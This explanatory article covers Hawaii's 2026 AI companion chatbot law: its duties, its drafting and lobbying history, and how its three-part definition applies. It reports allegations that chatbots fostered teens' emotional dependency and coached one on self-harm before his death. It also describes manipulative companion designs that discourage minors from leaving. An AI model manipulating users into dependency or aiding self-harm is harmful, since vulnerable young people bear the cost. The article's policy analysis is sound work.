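# Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act (SB3001)

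## What the Act is and what prompted it

Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act is a state consumer protection law about companion chatbots, which are programs that carry on a continuing, personal conversation with a user. Both chambers of the legislature gave the bill, SB3001, final approval on May 6, 2026. Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14, when it became Act 248 and took effect immediately, according to the signed text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). Green signed a second AI bill the same day, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies' duty to file a yearly report with the state Department of Health starts later, on January 1, 2028. Each report counts crisis referrals from the preceding calendar year, so the first ones will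 cover 2027.

The Act applies to operators, the people or companies that develop an AI companion and make it available to the public. An operator must tell users that the companion is artificial intelligence if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows or is reasonably certain that a user is under eighteen, it must always disclose this, either through a disclaimer that stays on the screen or through a notice at the start of each session plus an hourly reminder to take a break. For users of any age, the operator must have a protocol for messages about suicide and self-harm that includes reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service. It must also use evidence-based methods to measure the risk. It may not present the companion as professional mental health care, and it must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from passing as human during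 a crisis or encouraging users to injure other people. For minors, the operator may not give rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase use or let the companion discourage a user from leaving. It must also take reasonable measures to protect minors from sexual content and give families tools to manage screen time. Any violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Hawaii's general consumer protection statute, but the Act does not itself give injured users a right to sue.

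### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot runs on a language model, software that generates text by predicting what is likely to follow the text before it. On its own, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and has no settled character, so developers add both. To create the character, they or the users write a description of someone with a name, a history and a way of talking. The software puts this description before every conversation to keep the replies consistent with it. To add memory, the software stores details from earlier chats and feeds the relevant ones back to the model later. If a girl mentions on Monday that she is dreading a chemistry exam, the app might open on Thursday with a question about how it went. To her, this looks much like being remembered, although nobody has been thinking about her since Monday.

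Character.AI is the best-known example in the litigation over these products. Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* describes it as a platform where users talk with fictional characters. People mainly use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for tasks, like drafting a letter or fixing a bug. A customer service bot has a narrower purpose, such as helping a customer find a missing parcel, and the conversation has no reason to continue after that.

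The same model can power all three, so they differ more in design and use than in the underlying technology. They also overlap, since general assistants can store details about their users too, and people confide in them. Hawaii's legislators drew the line with a three-part definition based on memory of past sessions, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

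### The legislature's findings

The legislature's findings in Act 248, which explain why it acted, list five concerns, mainly about minors.

The legislature's first concern is systems that imitate feelings, companionship or emotional dependency in ways that may confuse or harm a child. The second is design that prolongs use through gamification, emotional reinforcement and "simulated relational attachment". The third is that minors have relied on chatbots for emotional support, mental health guidance or help in a crisis, beyond what the systems can do or their makers intended. The fourth is that a child may mistake the software for a person or a sentient being. The last is exposure to sexualized content, grooming, encouragement of self-harm and other harmful material.

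These are the legislature's reasons for the Act, not a court's findings of fact. Legislators attributed the concerns to news reporting, academic research and public safety investigations, but cited no particular study or investigation. The list describes manipulative design and reliance in crises as things that already happen, but presents the other concerns as possibilities, using phrases such as what "may" confuse a child, "risk" and "potential".

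Testimony from March 2026 explains some of the reasoning behind the Act. Hayashi (2026), the state's superintendent of education, told a House committee that minors may lack the maturity to tell simulated empathy from real empathy, and supported keeping companion-style systems away from all students under eighteen, which goes much further than the Act does. The State Council on Mental Health, an advisory body whose testimony the committee also received, was more measured. It accepted that some research finds limited benefits from mental health chatbots, particularly for mild to moderate distress, but called their performance in crises uneven and possibly unsafe. On the worry that users will mistake chatbots for people, the Council argued that a young person may know at the outset that they are talking to a chatbot, but that the distinction may matter less as their distress grows and they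 simply want a response.

In its findings, the legislature called for special protection of minors, but it also wanted to avoid forcing technology companies to check ages by collecting identity documents, the most direct way to establish who is a minor.

### The New Mexico verdict against Meta

The only court case in the Act's findings is about social media. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company in December 2023. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, which the New Mexico Department of Justice says is the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act.

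Hawaii's legislators cited the verdict as proof that states can hold technology companies to account for addictive design. A federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what other people post on them, so New Mexico's lawyers sued Meta over its own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher. They did so under a consumer protection statute, and Hawaii put its chatbot rules under a statute of the same kind. The verdict is weak evidence about how companion chatbots affect teenagers, though, because the case was about social media platforms such as Instagram.

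On August 6, after Hawaii had passed its bill, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in a second phase of the case, held without a jury, that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, which brought the total to $942 million. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people on its platforms longer, and that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people.

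Biedscheid also ordered changes to the platforms. Torrez's office says these include a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions with minors. The order also caps users under eighteen at 90 hours a month. The protections cover only children in New Mexico, and Education Week (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing them.

None of this is final, including the $375 million in Hawaii's findings, which is a trial court figure. Meta rejects the ruling and immediately said it would appeal, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Searchlight New Mexico reported that Meta had not yet appealed by August 26, though its lawyers had asked the judge to accept a $1.8 billion bond that would delay collection during an appeal.

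Later in August Meta reached a separate settlement, worth up to $18 billion over ten years, with a large coalition of other attorneys general. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Torrez complained that the settlement lacked New Mexico's chatbot ban, and that he was by then drafting state legislation to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion, but in a different case from the one Hawaii's legislators had in mind, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

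### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The findings mention no lawsuit over a death, but Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that works against sexual exploitation, cited two in testimony it submitted to the same hearing as Hayashi.

Megan Garcia filed the first of these lawsuits in October 2024, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age fourteen. Garcia alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, and that the chatbot contributed to his death. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the platform, and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders in 2024 and agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with it. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed past an early constitutional challenge.

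The mother's suit over her son's death never reached a verdict. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle all claims. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that none of the filings disclosed the terms. The claim that the chatbot helped cause the boy's death remains an allegation. The settlement is weak evidence either way, because companies settle both strong and weak claims to avoid a trial.

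The second suit concerns a general assistant. According to Imua Alliance, citing Reuters, a 2025 complaint in California alleged that ChatGPT had coached a teenager on methods of self-harm before his death. Parental controls for ChatGPT followed, though they do not amount to an admission. The case is an awkward fit for a law about AI companions, because most people use ChatGPT for homework and email.

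OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has faced further lawsuits since Hawaii's Act took effect. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints on October 14, 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. These suits came too late to influence the Act, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations.

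### How many teenagers use companions

To show how widely teenagers use AI companions, Imua Alliance's testimony relied on a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that assesses media and technology for families. Of the teenagers surveyed, aged 13 to 17, 72 percent had used an AI companion and 52 percent were regular users. The 72 percent figure is widely quoted, but it includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. The legislature's concern was closer to the 33 percent who used companions for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support, friendship and romance.

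A second 2025 study, which was nationally representative, asked about chatbots in general and found that about one in eight people aged 12 to 21 used them for mental health advice. Of those who did, 66 percent sought it at least monthly and more than 93 percent found it helpful. The last figure suggests that many young people value the advice, but it measures only whether they felt helped, and a lonely person may well feel helped by a reply that a clinician would find alarming. In its testimony, Imua Alliance quoted the percentages from both surveys without the sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate the margins of error from it.

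Neither survey measures harm, but alongside the federal health figures in the same testimony, they suggest how often a companion chatbot's users will be in trouble. In 2023, 20 percent of American high school students seriously considered suicide and 9 percent attempted it. At these rates, any chatbot popular among teenagers will receive messages from suicidal ones, whether or not chatbots make anyone worse. That is enough to support the argument for a crisis protocol. Arguing for restrictions on how companions hold a minor's attention also requires evidence that the attachment itself does damage.

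### How Hawaii labels its drafts

The Act's full legislative name is S.B. No. 3001, S.D. 2, H.D. 3, C.D. 1. The bill went through two amended Senate drafts (S.D.), three House drafts (H.D.) and one conference draft (C.D.), which negotiators from both chambers write together when the House and Senate texts differ. The conference draft, usually shortened to CD1, became law.

The labels matter because the drafts differ in substance. SD2, the version before the House committee in March, would have applied to "conversational artificial intelligence services", a much broader class of software than AI companions. It would have sent the annual reports to the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs and taken effect on July 1, 2050. CD1 applies to AI companions, sends the reports to the Department of Health and took effect when it was signed.

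The Act's operative duties apply only to AI companions. Hawai'i House Democrats' *HAWAIʻI STATE LEGISLATURE PASSES SB3001 CD1*, which announced final passage, named the right draft but used older wording, incorrectly describing the duties as falling on operators of "conversational artificial intelligence platforms". Some of that older wording remains in the Act itself, where the legislature gives its purpose as protecting people from unsafe design in "conversational and companion-style" systems.

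## How the bill passed and who shaped it

SB3001 had eight sponsors, all Democratic senators, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. They introduced it on January 23, 2026. The Senate passed it 25 to 0 on March 10, and the first House committee approved it 6 to 0 on March 18. PolicyRisk, another tracker, lists a later House vote of 49 to 0. Both chambers gave the bill final approval a little over three months after it was introduced.

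The text changed a great deal between those votes. Three Senate committees and three House committees amended it, and the Senate then rejected the House's version. The chairs of all six committees signed a compromise, which they explained in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026). The bill had seven versions, including the one introduced.

| Version | Who wrote it and when | Main changes |
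|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Eight senators, January 23 | Covered conversational AI services, including guest users; hourly reminders for minors |
| SD1 | Senate Commerce and Consumer Protection, and Labor and Technology; February 10, 3–0 in each | Reminders every three hours; guests and the duty to prevent suicide content removed; data and advertising limits added for minors |
| SD2 | Senate Judiciary; March 4, 5–0 | Data and advertising limits extended to all users |
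| HD1 | House Economic Development & Technology; March 18, 6–0 | Data and advertising limits removed; customer service bots excluded |
| HD2 | House Consumer Protection & Commerce; hearing March 24 | Rules on emotional dependency added; Office of Consumer Protection allowed to sue |
| HD3 | House Judiciary & Hawaiian Affairs; report April 8 | Emotional dependency and romantic relationships defined |
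| CD1 | Conference committee; report April 29 | "AI companion" replaced the broader term; hourly reminders restored for minors; effective on signing |

The 2050 effective date in several drafts was a placeholder. The Senate committees inserted it in SD1 "to encourage further discussion", and in the same draft set July 1, 2027 as the date companies' duties would begin.

### What Google asked for

SD1 was the most important rewrite before the conference, and very few people had testified on the version it replaced. The file of written testimony for February 10, which opens with the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), contains submissions from four state agencies, Google and one small AI firm, but none from child safety groups. The groups that later fought over the bill got involved in March, after it had reached the House.

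Google supported the bill. Its representative, Nahelani Parsons, said that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the industry. Parsons also said that Google's assistant, Gemini, already had safeguards against simulating human-like relationships with users under eighteen and referred users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Google's support is not surprising, because a law that demands what a company says it already does requires little change from that company and also binds its competitors. Google made eight requests, and the Senate committees granted seven at least in part.

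| Google's request, February 10 | Result in SD1 | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours, not every hour | Granted | Reversed |
| Delete the duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Granted | Still deleted |
| Delete notices about suitability for minors and the operator's duty of care | Granted | Still deleted |
| Rewrite the clause on account tools for families | Granted in part | Replaced by tools for screen time and account settings |
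| Delete the clause making violations an unfair or deceptive practice | Refused | Clause remains |
| Leave out guests who have no account | Granted | Still left out |
| Leave out chatbots embedded in other products | Granted | Overtaken by the new definition |
| Allow a year to prepare | Granted | Reversed |

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026) does not attribute any change to Google. The committees wrote that they wanted to remove "duplicative and vague provisions" and align the bill with other states' laws. Google had given much the same reasons. For example, it had argued for the three-hour interval because California and New York already used it.

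Of the requested changes, deleting the duty to prevent suicide content has the most serious consequences. As introduced, the bill required operators to have one protocol for responding when a user brought up suicide or self-harm and another for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Google called the second duplicative, and technically infeasible because its products give no response at all once they identify a violating prompt or output. The committees agreed that it was duplicative, but the two overlapped only in part. Both involved a referral to a crisis service, but only the second was aimed at preventing a chatbot from describing a method of self-harm to a teenager twenty messages after giving them a hotline number. The deletion also fits poorly with the wish to match other states, because California's law requires a protocol against such content, as Imua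 Alliance later told the House. Under SD1, operators still had to report each year on their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation, though the draft no longer required them to have any.

Google argued that the bill should exclude guests because a company can meet the requirements only when a user is logged in. This is plausible for parental controls, which require an account. It is much less convincing for a crisis referral or a notice at the start of a chat, since a company can provide both without knowing who the user is.

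As examples of embedded chatbots, Google cited Google Maps, where generative AI suggests places to visit, and Google Docs, where Gemini summarizes documents. Neither looks much like a companion. The January text was already unclear about embedded systems. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered systems integrated into another platform, but a few lines later exempted any feature within software that was not itself a conversational AI service. Google asked the committees to strike the first passage. They did, leaving only the exemption, which became the most disputed sentence in the bill.

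State agencies also shaped SD1. The Office of Consumer Protection, part of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, asked for and got a stronger link to Hawaii's consumer protection statute, the opposite of what Google wanted. On constitutional advice from the Attorney General's office, the committees also made a change Google had not requested, dropping a rule against chatbots claiming to be sentient or making romantic remarks to minors.

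Google proposed one more change in its testimony for the House hearing on March 24, filed with that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). It asked lawmakers to replace the clause on privacy tools with one on tools for managing "screen time and account settings". The conference committee adopted almost the same wording and added that operators must make the tools available automatically.

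### The other companies and trade groups

Aidgentic, a small firm that builds AI automation for small and midsize businesses, opposed the bill at the February hearing. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, argued that legislators had put the duties on the wrong companies. Kubo said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and control their core safety behavior, while a local agency that builds on top of a model cannot guarantee the model's output. Kubo compared this to holding a website builder liable for a flaw in the web browser.

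Aidgentic was right about who bore the duties, since the January text expressly shielded a model's developer from liability for a chatbot that someone else had built on it. But Aidgentic's objection overstated what the bill required. The bill mostly called for protocols and "reasonable" measures, not a guarantee that no harmful message would ever appear, and a firm that builds an application can add its own filters and crisis messages around a model it does not own. The final text probably doesn't cover an automation agency unless it also sells AI companions.

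NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free expression and free enterprise online, opposed the bill in the House. It supported the basic ideas, including disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards against sexual content for minors, but objected that the definition of a conversational AI service was too broad. It said the definition could cover tutoring tools, medical triage assistants and legal self-help applications, and that the exemption for services on "a narrow and discrete topic" gave companies no workable test. NetChoice also argued that annual reports on safety protocols would show bad actors how to evade them. That argument has some merit for detailed descriptions of how a company detects suicidal messages, but none for a yearly count of referrals.

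TechNet, a network of technology executives, raised concerns about the bill but did not oppose it outright. It said the bill had begun as a transparency and safety measure but had grown to regulate product design and data.

Phone companies use chatbots to answer billing questions, and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, wanted an explicit exclusion for bots that only do customer service. The House committee marked CTIA's letter as late, with a warning that members might not consider late testimony. The text of HD1 nevertheless contains CTIA's proposed exclusion word for word.

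By April the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association had also come out against the bill, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on HD3 (2026). Google still supported it.

### The groups that wanted a stronger bill

Two advocacy groups, like Hayashi, submitted testimony for the March 18 hearing. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle non-profit that campaigns for accountability in generative AI, supported the bill but asked for two changes. Its co-founder, Jai Jaisimha, wanted to remove the exemption for embedded chatbots, because it would exclude Gemini and Meta AI, and to add a private right of action, which would let users sue for themselves. Jaisimha said that California, Washington and Oregon all gave residents this right, and that technology companies had stayed neutral on it in all three states.

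The Young People's Alliance, a youth-led organization with 2,400 students on 72 campuses, opposed the bill as too weak. House committees recorded it as only offering comments, but both of its submissions are headed "In Opposition". Its co-founder, Mick Tobin, made the same two points as Jaisimha, with more telling examples of embedded chatbots. Snapchat's My AI sits at the top of a teenager's list of chats and remembers past conversations, yet Snapchat could call it just a feature of a social media app.

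Tobin's larger objection was that SB3001 regulated labels but not product design. A chatbot could disclose that it was software and still tell a child, "No one will ever understand you the way I do." Tobin reported that people harmed by chatbots say disclosure helps them understand logically that a chatbot is not sentient, but they still feel that it is an emotional partner. This was secondhand testimony, not a study, but the State Council on Mental Health had a similar worry about young users in distress.

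The health and education agencies demanded less. The State Health Planning and Development Agency, the State Council on Mental Health and the governor's Office of Wellness and Resilience all supported the bill, though the Council called it a starting point. The Office of Wellness and Resilience cited a November 2025 advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warned that chatbots had already interacted unsafely with vulnerable people. It argued that chatbots amplify existing vulnerabilities, so children with histories of abuse or neglect are the most likely to seek a companion and the least equipped to notice manipulation.

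In February, the Office of Consumer Protection asked for money to hire a technologist who could explain to its lawyers how an AI system works. In March, it said a technologist, an attorney and an investigator would cost $450,000. The conference committee's list of changes includes no appropriation.

### The data and advertising rules that disappeared

For about a month, SB3001 also included privacy rules. The Office of Consumer Protection had suggested in February that companies should collect and keep only the data they need to run the service. In SD1, the Senate committees added four privacy rules for minors. Operators would have had to limit the personal data they collected, used and kept, and take extra care with sensitive data, such as anything revealing a user's emotional state or health. They also would have been barred from using minors' data for targeted advertising and from profiling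 minors for "engagement optimization or behavioral manipulation". The Senate Judiciary Committee then extended all four rules to adults, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's report on SD2 (2026).

The extension had a practical advantage because operators would not have needed to work out which users were children. It also gave the industry much more to object to. NetChoice argued that targeted advertising pays for free digital services, that a ban would drive out smaller companies, and that nobody had shown that advertising caused the harms the bill addressed. It added that a user who expresses frustration in a chat reveals an emotional state, so operators would have to treat practically every conversation as sensitive data. This last argument is a good one, because people constantly tell companion chatbots how they feel, and a special category is not much use if it includes nearly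 everything.

NetChoice's claim that the data rules had no meaningful connection to safety was less persuasive. In its findings, the legislature criticized design that prolongs use, and profiling a lonely user to learn what keeps that person talking is close to the center of that concern. A narrower draft could have kept the profiling ban, at least for minors, and left advertising to a general privacy law.

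The House committee removed all four rules in HD1 and gave no reason in the Hawaii State Legislature's report on that draft (2026). It left in the definitions of "personal data" and "sensitive data", although the rest of the bill no longer used those terms. The Office of Consumer Protection pointed this out at the next hearing.

Others did not notice the change. In a letter of March 22, TechNet criticized the advertising and profiling rules, two days after the committee had reported that they were no longer in the bill. On March 24, Imua Alliance praised the bill for including them. The State Health Planning and Development Agency was still supporting hourly reminders when the draft required them only every three hours. Google itself praised the bill for restricting "romantic or sentient personas", a restriction the Senate had removed in February. The testimony is therefore good evidence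 of what each group wanted, but not of what a given draft contained.

### The rival House bill, HB 1782

The Young People's Alliance had a different bill in mind. HB 1782 covered both conversational AI services and "AI companion systems", and its central section was a list of things that chatbots must not do with minors. Companies would have had to take reasonable measures against five kinds of output:

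- leading a minor to believe the chatbot was human or sentient, unless a clear disclosure came with it
- manipulative techniques intended to foster emotional dependency
- suggesting that the chatbot was capable of a romantic or sexual relationship with the minor
- techniques designed to prolong use, such as artificial rewards, simulated exclusivity or pressure to keep talking
- appearing to provide professional mental health, medical or therapeutic services

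It also gave families a private right of action. The House Judiciary & Hawaiian Affairs Committee accepted amendments from the Attorney General's office on March 5. Tobin testified that by March 24 the bill had passed the House and was moving through the Senate. The testimony on SB3001 does not cover what happened to the bill after that.

Parts of HB 1782 still ended up in SB3001. The Office of Consumer Protection had pointed to HB 1782 as the model for the data rules. HD2 used HB 1782's phrase "manipulative techniques intended to foster emotional dependency". The next committee added definitions of emotional dependency and of romantic and sexual relationships, which the Alliance had said SB3001 needed. For a few weeks in April, the House version was much closer to what the Alliance had asked for.

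The conference committee removed most of this. It kept one narrower rule on emotional manipulation, which bars an operator from letting a companion discourage a minor from ending the conversation. It also chose the term "AI companion", which is close to HB 1782's "AI companion system", but did not explain where its definition came from. SB3001 never included the private right of action.

### Did Hawaii copy an industry template?

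While the House was considering the bill in March, *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, identified it as one of six strikingly similar chatbot bills. The others were in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favored companies. All restricted victims' ability to sue, and all but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service. All also had careful wording about when a company must treat a user as a child, which in Hawaii's bill was "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

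Transformer concluded that the similarities suggested some form of coordination. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, said that lobbyists were supplying full bill texts. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but neither it nor the sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about Google's role. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that counts Google among its members, offered the closest thing to a defense. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi had not seen any model bill, but said that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

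The states almost certainly shared text. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by the law firm Orrick, describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's. But state legislators routinely copy from one another, with or without a lobbyist's help, so shared wording shows that there was a common source, not who wrote it.

Hawaii's own drafts give mixed evidence. All three features that Transformer picked out were in the January text, before Google testified, so they cannot have come from Google's public requests. But a company that had written the bill would hardly have needed to ask for eight changes to it. A sponsor may have started from industry-friendly wording and made it tougher, which would explain why a definition covered embedded systems and then exempted them, though careless drafting would explain this just as well.

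The wording about minors is weaker evidence of industry influence than Transformer's account suggests, at least in Hawaii, because HB 1782 used nearly the same standard. The Young People's Alliance urged legislators to adopt HB 1782's language, but asked them to replace "reasonable certainty" with what a company "should reasonably know". The Chamber of Progress considered "reasonable certainty" too strict, arguing that it could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about how people behave.

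*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes five of Transformer's six states among the twelve with such laws: Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska and Hawaii. Nebraska's bill became law although Transformer had expected it to die in committee.

Hawaii's conference committee deleted the definition of a conversational AI service, and with it the exemption for embedded chatbots, which critics had attacked hardest. If the January bill did come from a template, legislators removed the part that mattered most to a company with a chatbot inside a larger product. They kept the standard for knowing that a user is a minor, and they did not add a right to sue under the Act itself. Critics got less than they wanted from the change, because the new definition is narrower in another way, covering only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship.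 Snapchat's My AI is no longer exempt merely because it is part of Snapchat, but the Act's duties apply to it only if it meets the test for a companion.

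## Which chatbots, companies and users are covered

The Act's duties apply only where the chatbot is an "AI companion", the company behind it is an "operator" and the person typing is a "user", as the Act defines those terms. The extra protections for minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. A company whose product falls outside these definitions does not have to meet any of the Act's requirements, including referrals to a suicide hotline.

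### The three-part test for an AI companion

The signed text, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things:

- keeping information about past sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and encourage the user to continue
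- asking emotional questions that the user did not invite and that go beyond a direct reply
- keeping up a continuing dialogue about personal matters

A system must do all three things on this list to be an AI companion, because the word "and" joins them. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it every night is not an AI companion if it never asks an unprompted emotional question.

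The word "designed" also matters, because people can become attached to software that nobody built for that purpose. In testimony filed alongside the Hawaii State Department of Education's, Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition cited OpenAI research from October 2025 that found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent of users, or 1.2 million people. That figure does not show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship with them. The Act leaves open whether "designed" refers to what a company intended or to what its product's features do. A state lawyer would probably have to argue from the features and the marketing, since few companies write down that they want users to become emotionally attached.

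It is also unclear when a question counts as unprompted. On a narrow reading, the chatbot must raise the subject itself, for example by greeting a user with "Are you still feeling low about your dad?" On a broader reading, the chatbot can also ask the question while responding to a request. For example, a user might mention being laid off while asking for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot might write the letter and ask how they are coping. The broader reading fits the text better because the definition refers to questions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt, which implies that the user may have typed one first.

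Because a chatbot must have all three features to be covered, a developer could remove the uninvited questions from a companion, keep its memory and affectionate character, and argue that none of the Act's duties apply. Users might be slightly better off without the questions, but they would lose the crisis protocol and the Act's other protections. New York's legislature has since taken a different approach in S9051B, a bill on minors that had passed both houses when the law firm Fox Rothschild described it. That bill covers companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses, and it includes unprompted emotional questions among the features that companies may not offer to minors. A company that removed the questions would therefore comply with that restriction but still be covered by the bill.

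### How the wording compares with New York's

Hawaii's definition comes from a New York law that was already in force. That law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), contains the same three-part test and differs only in using "and/or" where Hawaii uses "or" in the opening list of technologies.

Hawaii's legislators did not copy the definitions that accompany the test in New York's statute. Under New York's statute, human relationships include "intimate, romantic or platonic interactions or companionship", so a chatbot can be a companion without any romance. A Hawaii court would probably reach the same conclusion from the ordinary meaning of "relationship". New York also defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that detects emotional signals in text, voices or video. Hawaii uses the phrase without defining it, but this matters little because any system using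 artificial intelligence can qualify.

Hawaii's bigger omission is New York's three exclusions, which exempt customer service systems, systems that a business uses only internally, and systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The third exclusion gives the maker of a general assistant a ready defense in New York, but in Hawaii the company would have to show that its product does not meet the test.

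### What the earlier drafts covered

Before the conference committee rewrote it, the bill applied to "conversational artificial intelligence services". These were publicly accessible programs that primarily simulate human conversation through text, images or sound. A program needed no memory, emotional questions or personal dialogue to qualify, so the exclusions determined how far the bill reached. HD1, the March version of the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had seven. They removed:

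- products designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers
- features within other software that was not itself a conversational AI service
- chatbots limited to a narrow and discrete topic
- products designed and marketed mainly for businesses
- voice assistants for consumer devices, such as smart speakers
- tools that a business used only internally
- customer service bots

HD2 dropped all seven and put nothing in their place, so the bill now covered almost any public chatbot, including one that answered questions about a phone bill. Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told the next committee that his group had secured definitions that did not exempt the large technology companies.

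In testimony for April 1, filed with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026), companies and trade groups asked for the exclusions to be restored. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that the draft could cover customer service bots, productivity tools, wellness applications, AI tutors, language apps and research tools. Charter Communications, the state's largest broadband provider, asked for only four exclusions and left out the one for features within other software. Its request shows that legislators could have exempted service bots without also exempting a chatbot inside a social media app.

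CTIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the full list of exclusions. They presented their proposed text as a return to HD1 or something similar, but HD1 had excluded only voice-activated assistants for consumer devices, and their text also excluded text-activated ones. A company could have argued that this exempted any assistant that people type to on a phone.

HD3 kept the broad definition without any exclusions. The conference committee then replaced it with New York's test. The Act covers fewer chatbots than HD1 would have, because most chatbots do not simulate a relationship, but it includes companion chatbots built into social media apps and smart speakers, which HD1 excluded. Google had asked in February for embedded chatbots to be left out of the bill. Most of its examples, such as Google Maps, do fall outside the Act, but only because they do not ask people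 how they are feeling.

### Applying the test to five chatbots

The table gives the likely result for five kinds of chatbot. No court has interpreted the definition, so these are readings of the text.

| Chatbot | Keeps past sessions | Asks uninvited emotional questions | Sustains personal dialogue | AI companion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated companion app | Yes | Usually | Yes | Almost certainly |
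| General assistant with memory | Yes | Sometimes | If the user wants it | Uncertain, probably not |
| Chatbot in a social media app | Often | Varies by product | Often | Uncertain |
| Homework tutor | Yes, about schoolwork | Rarely | No | Probably not |
| Shop's service bot | Perhaps past orders | No | No | No |

Dedicated companion apps are clearly covered, because they are marketed for remembering users and asking about their feelings. The only real doubt concerns platforms that host many characters, where one may act as a user's boyfriend and another may tell sea stories without ever asking about the user's day. Since the definition refers to a "system", a court would probably consider the platform as a whole, and the company could not avoid coverage by pointing to individual characters that don't meet the definition.

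General assistants are the hardest case, and the most important because so many people use them. ChatGPT can remember earlier chats, and a user can talk to it about a breakup every evening. OpenAI's best argument is that it designed ChatGPT for tasks and that any relationship is the user's own doing. It has some evidence for this for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began introducing a version without romantic language or implied feelings for every user it can identify as under eighteen. Google says it built similar safeguards into Gemini for minors. Neither measure is much evidence about the versions adults use, and the Act also protects adults.

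According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), parents can control features such as memory on a teenager's account. Without memory, an assistant lacks one of the three required features, at least for that teenager. But the definition concerns how a company designed a system, so one family's settings probably do not change whether the Act covers the assistant. On balance, an ordinary assistant seems to fall outside the Act, though a cautious company would provide the crisis referrals anyway. An assistant designed to have a warm personality and check on the user's mood may well be covered.

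The testimony leaves out facts needed to decide whether the Act covers a chatbot inside a social media app. Tobin told legislators that Snapchat's My AI remembers conversations, that children treat it like a friend, and that companies market such features as replacements for friends. If he is right, the marketing is good evidence of design. But he did not say whether My AI asks uninvited emotional questions, because the draft he was criticizing did not include this in its test. The state would need to show that it does before enforcing the Act against Snapchat.

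A homework tutor that remembers which fractions a student got wrong, and may ask whether the student is frustrated, probably falls outside the definition. That question is arguably emotional, but schoolwork is not a personal matter. The tutor might meet the definition if the developer gave it a name and had it ask about friends and family each afternoon. A shop's customer service bot is further from the definition, even if it remembers a customer's last three orders.

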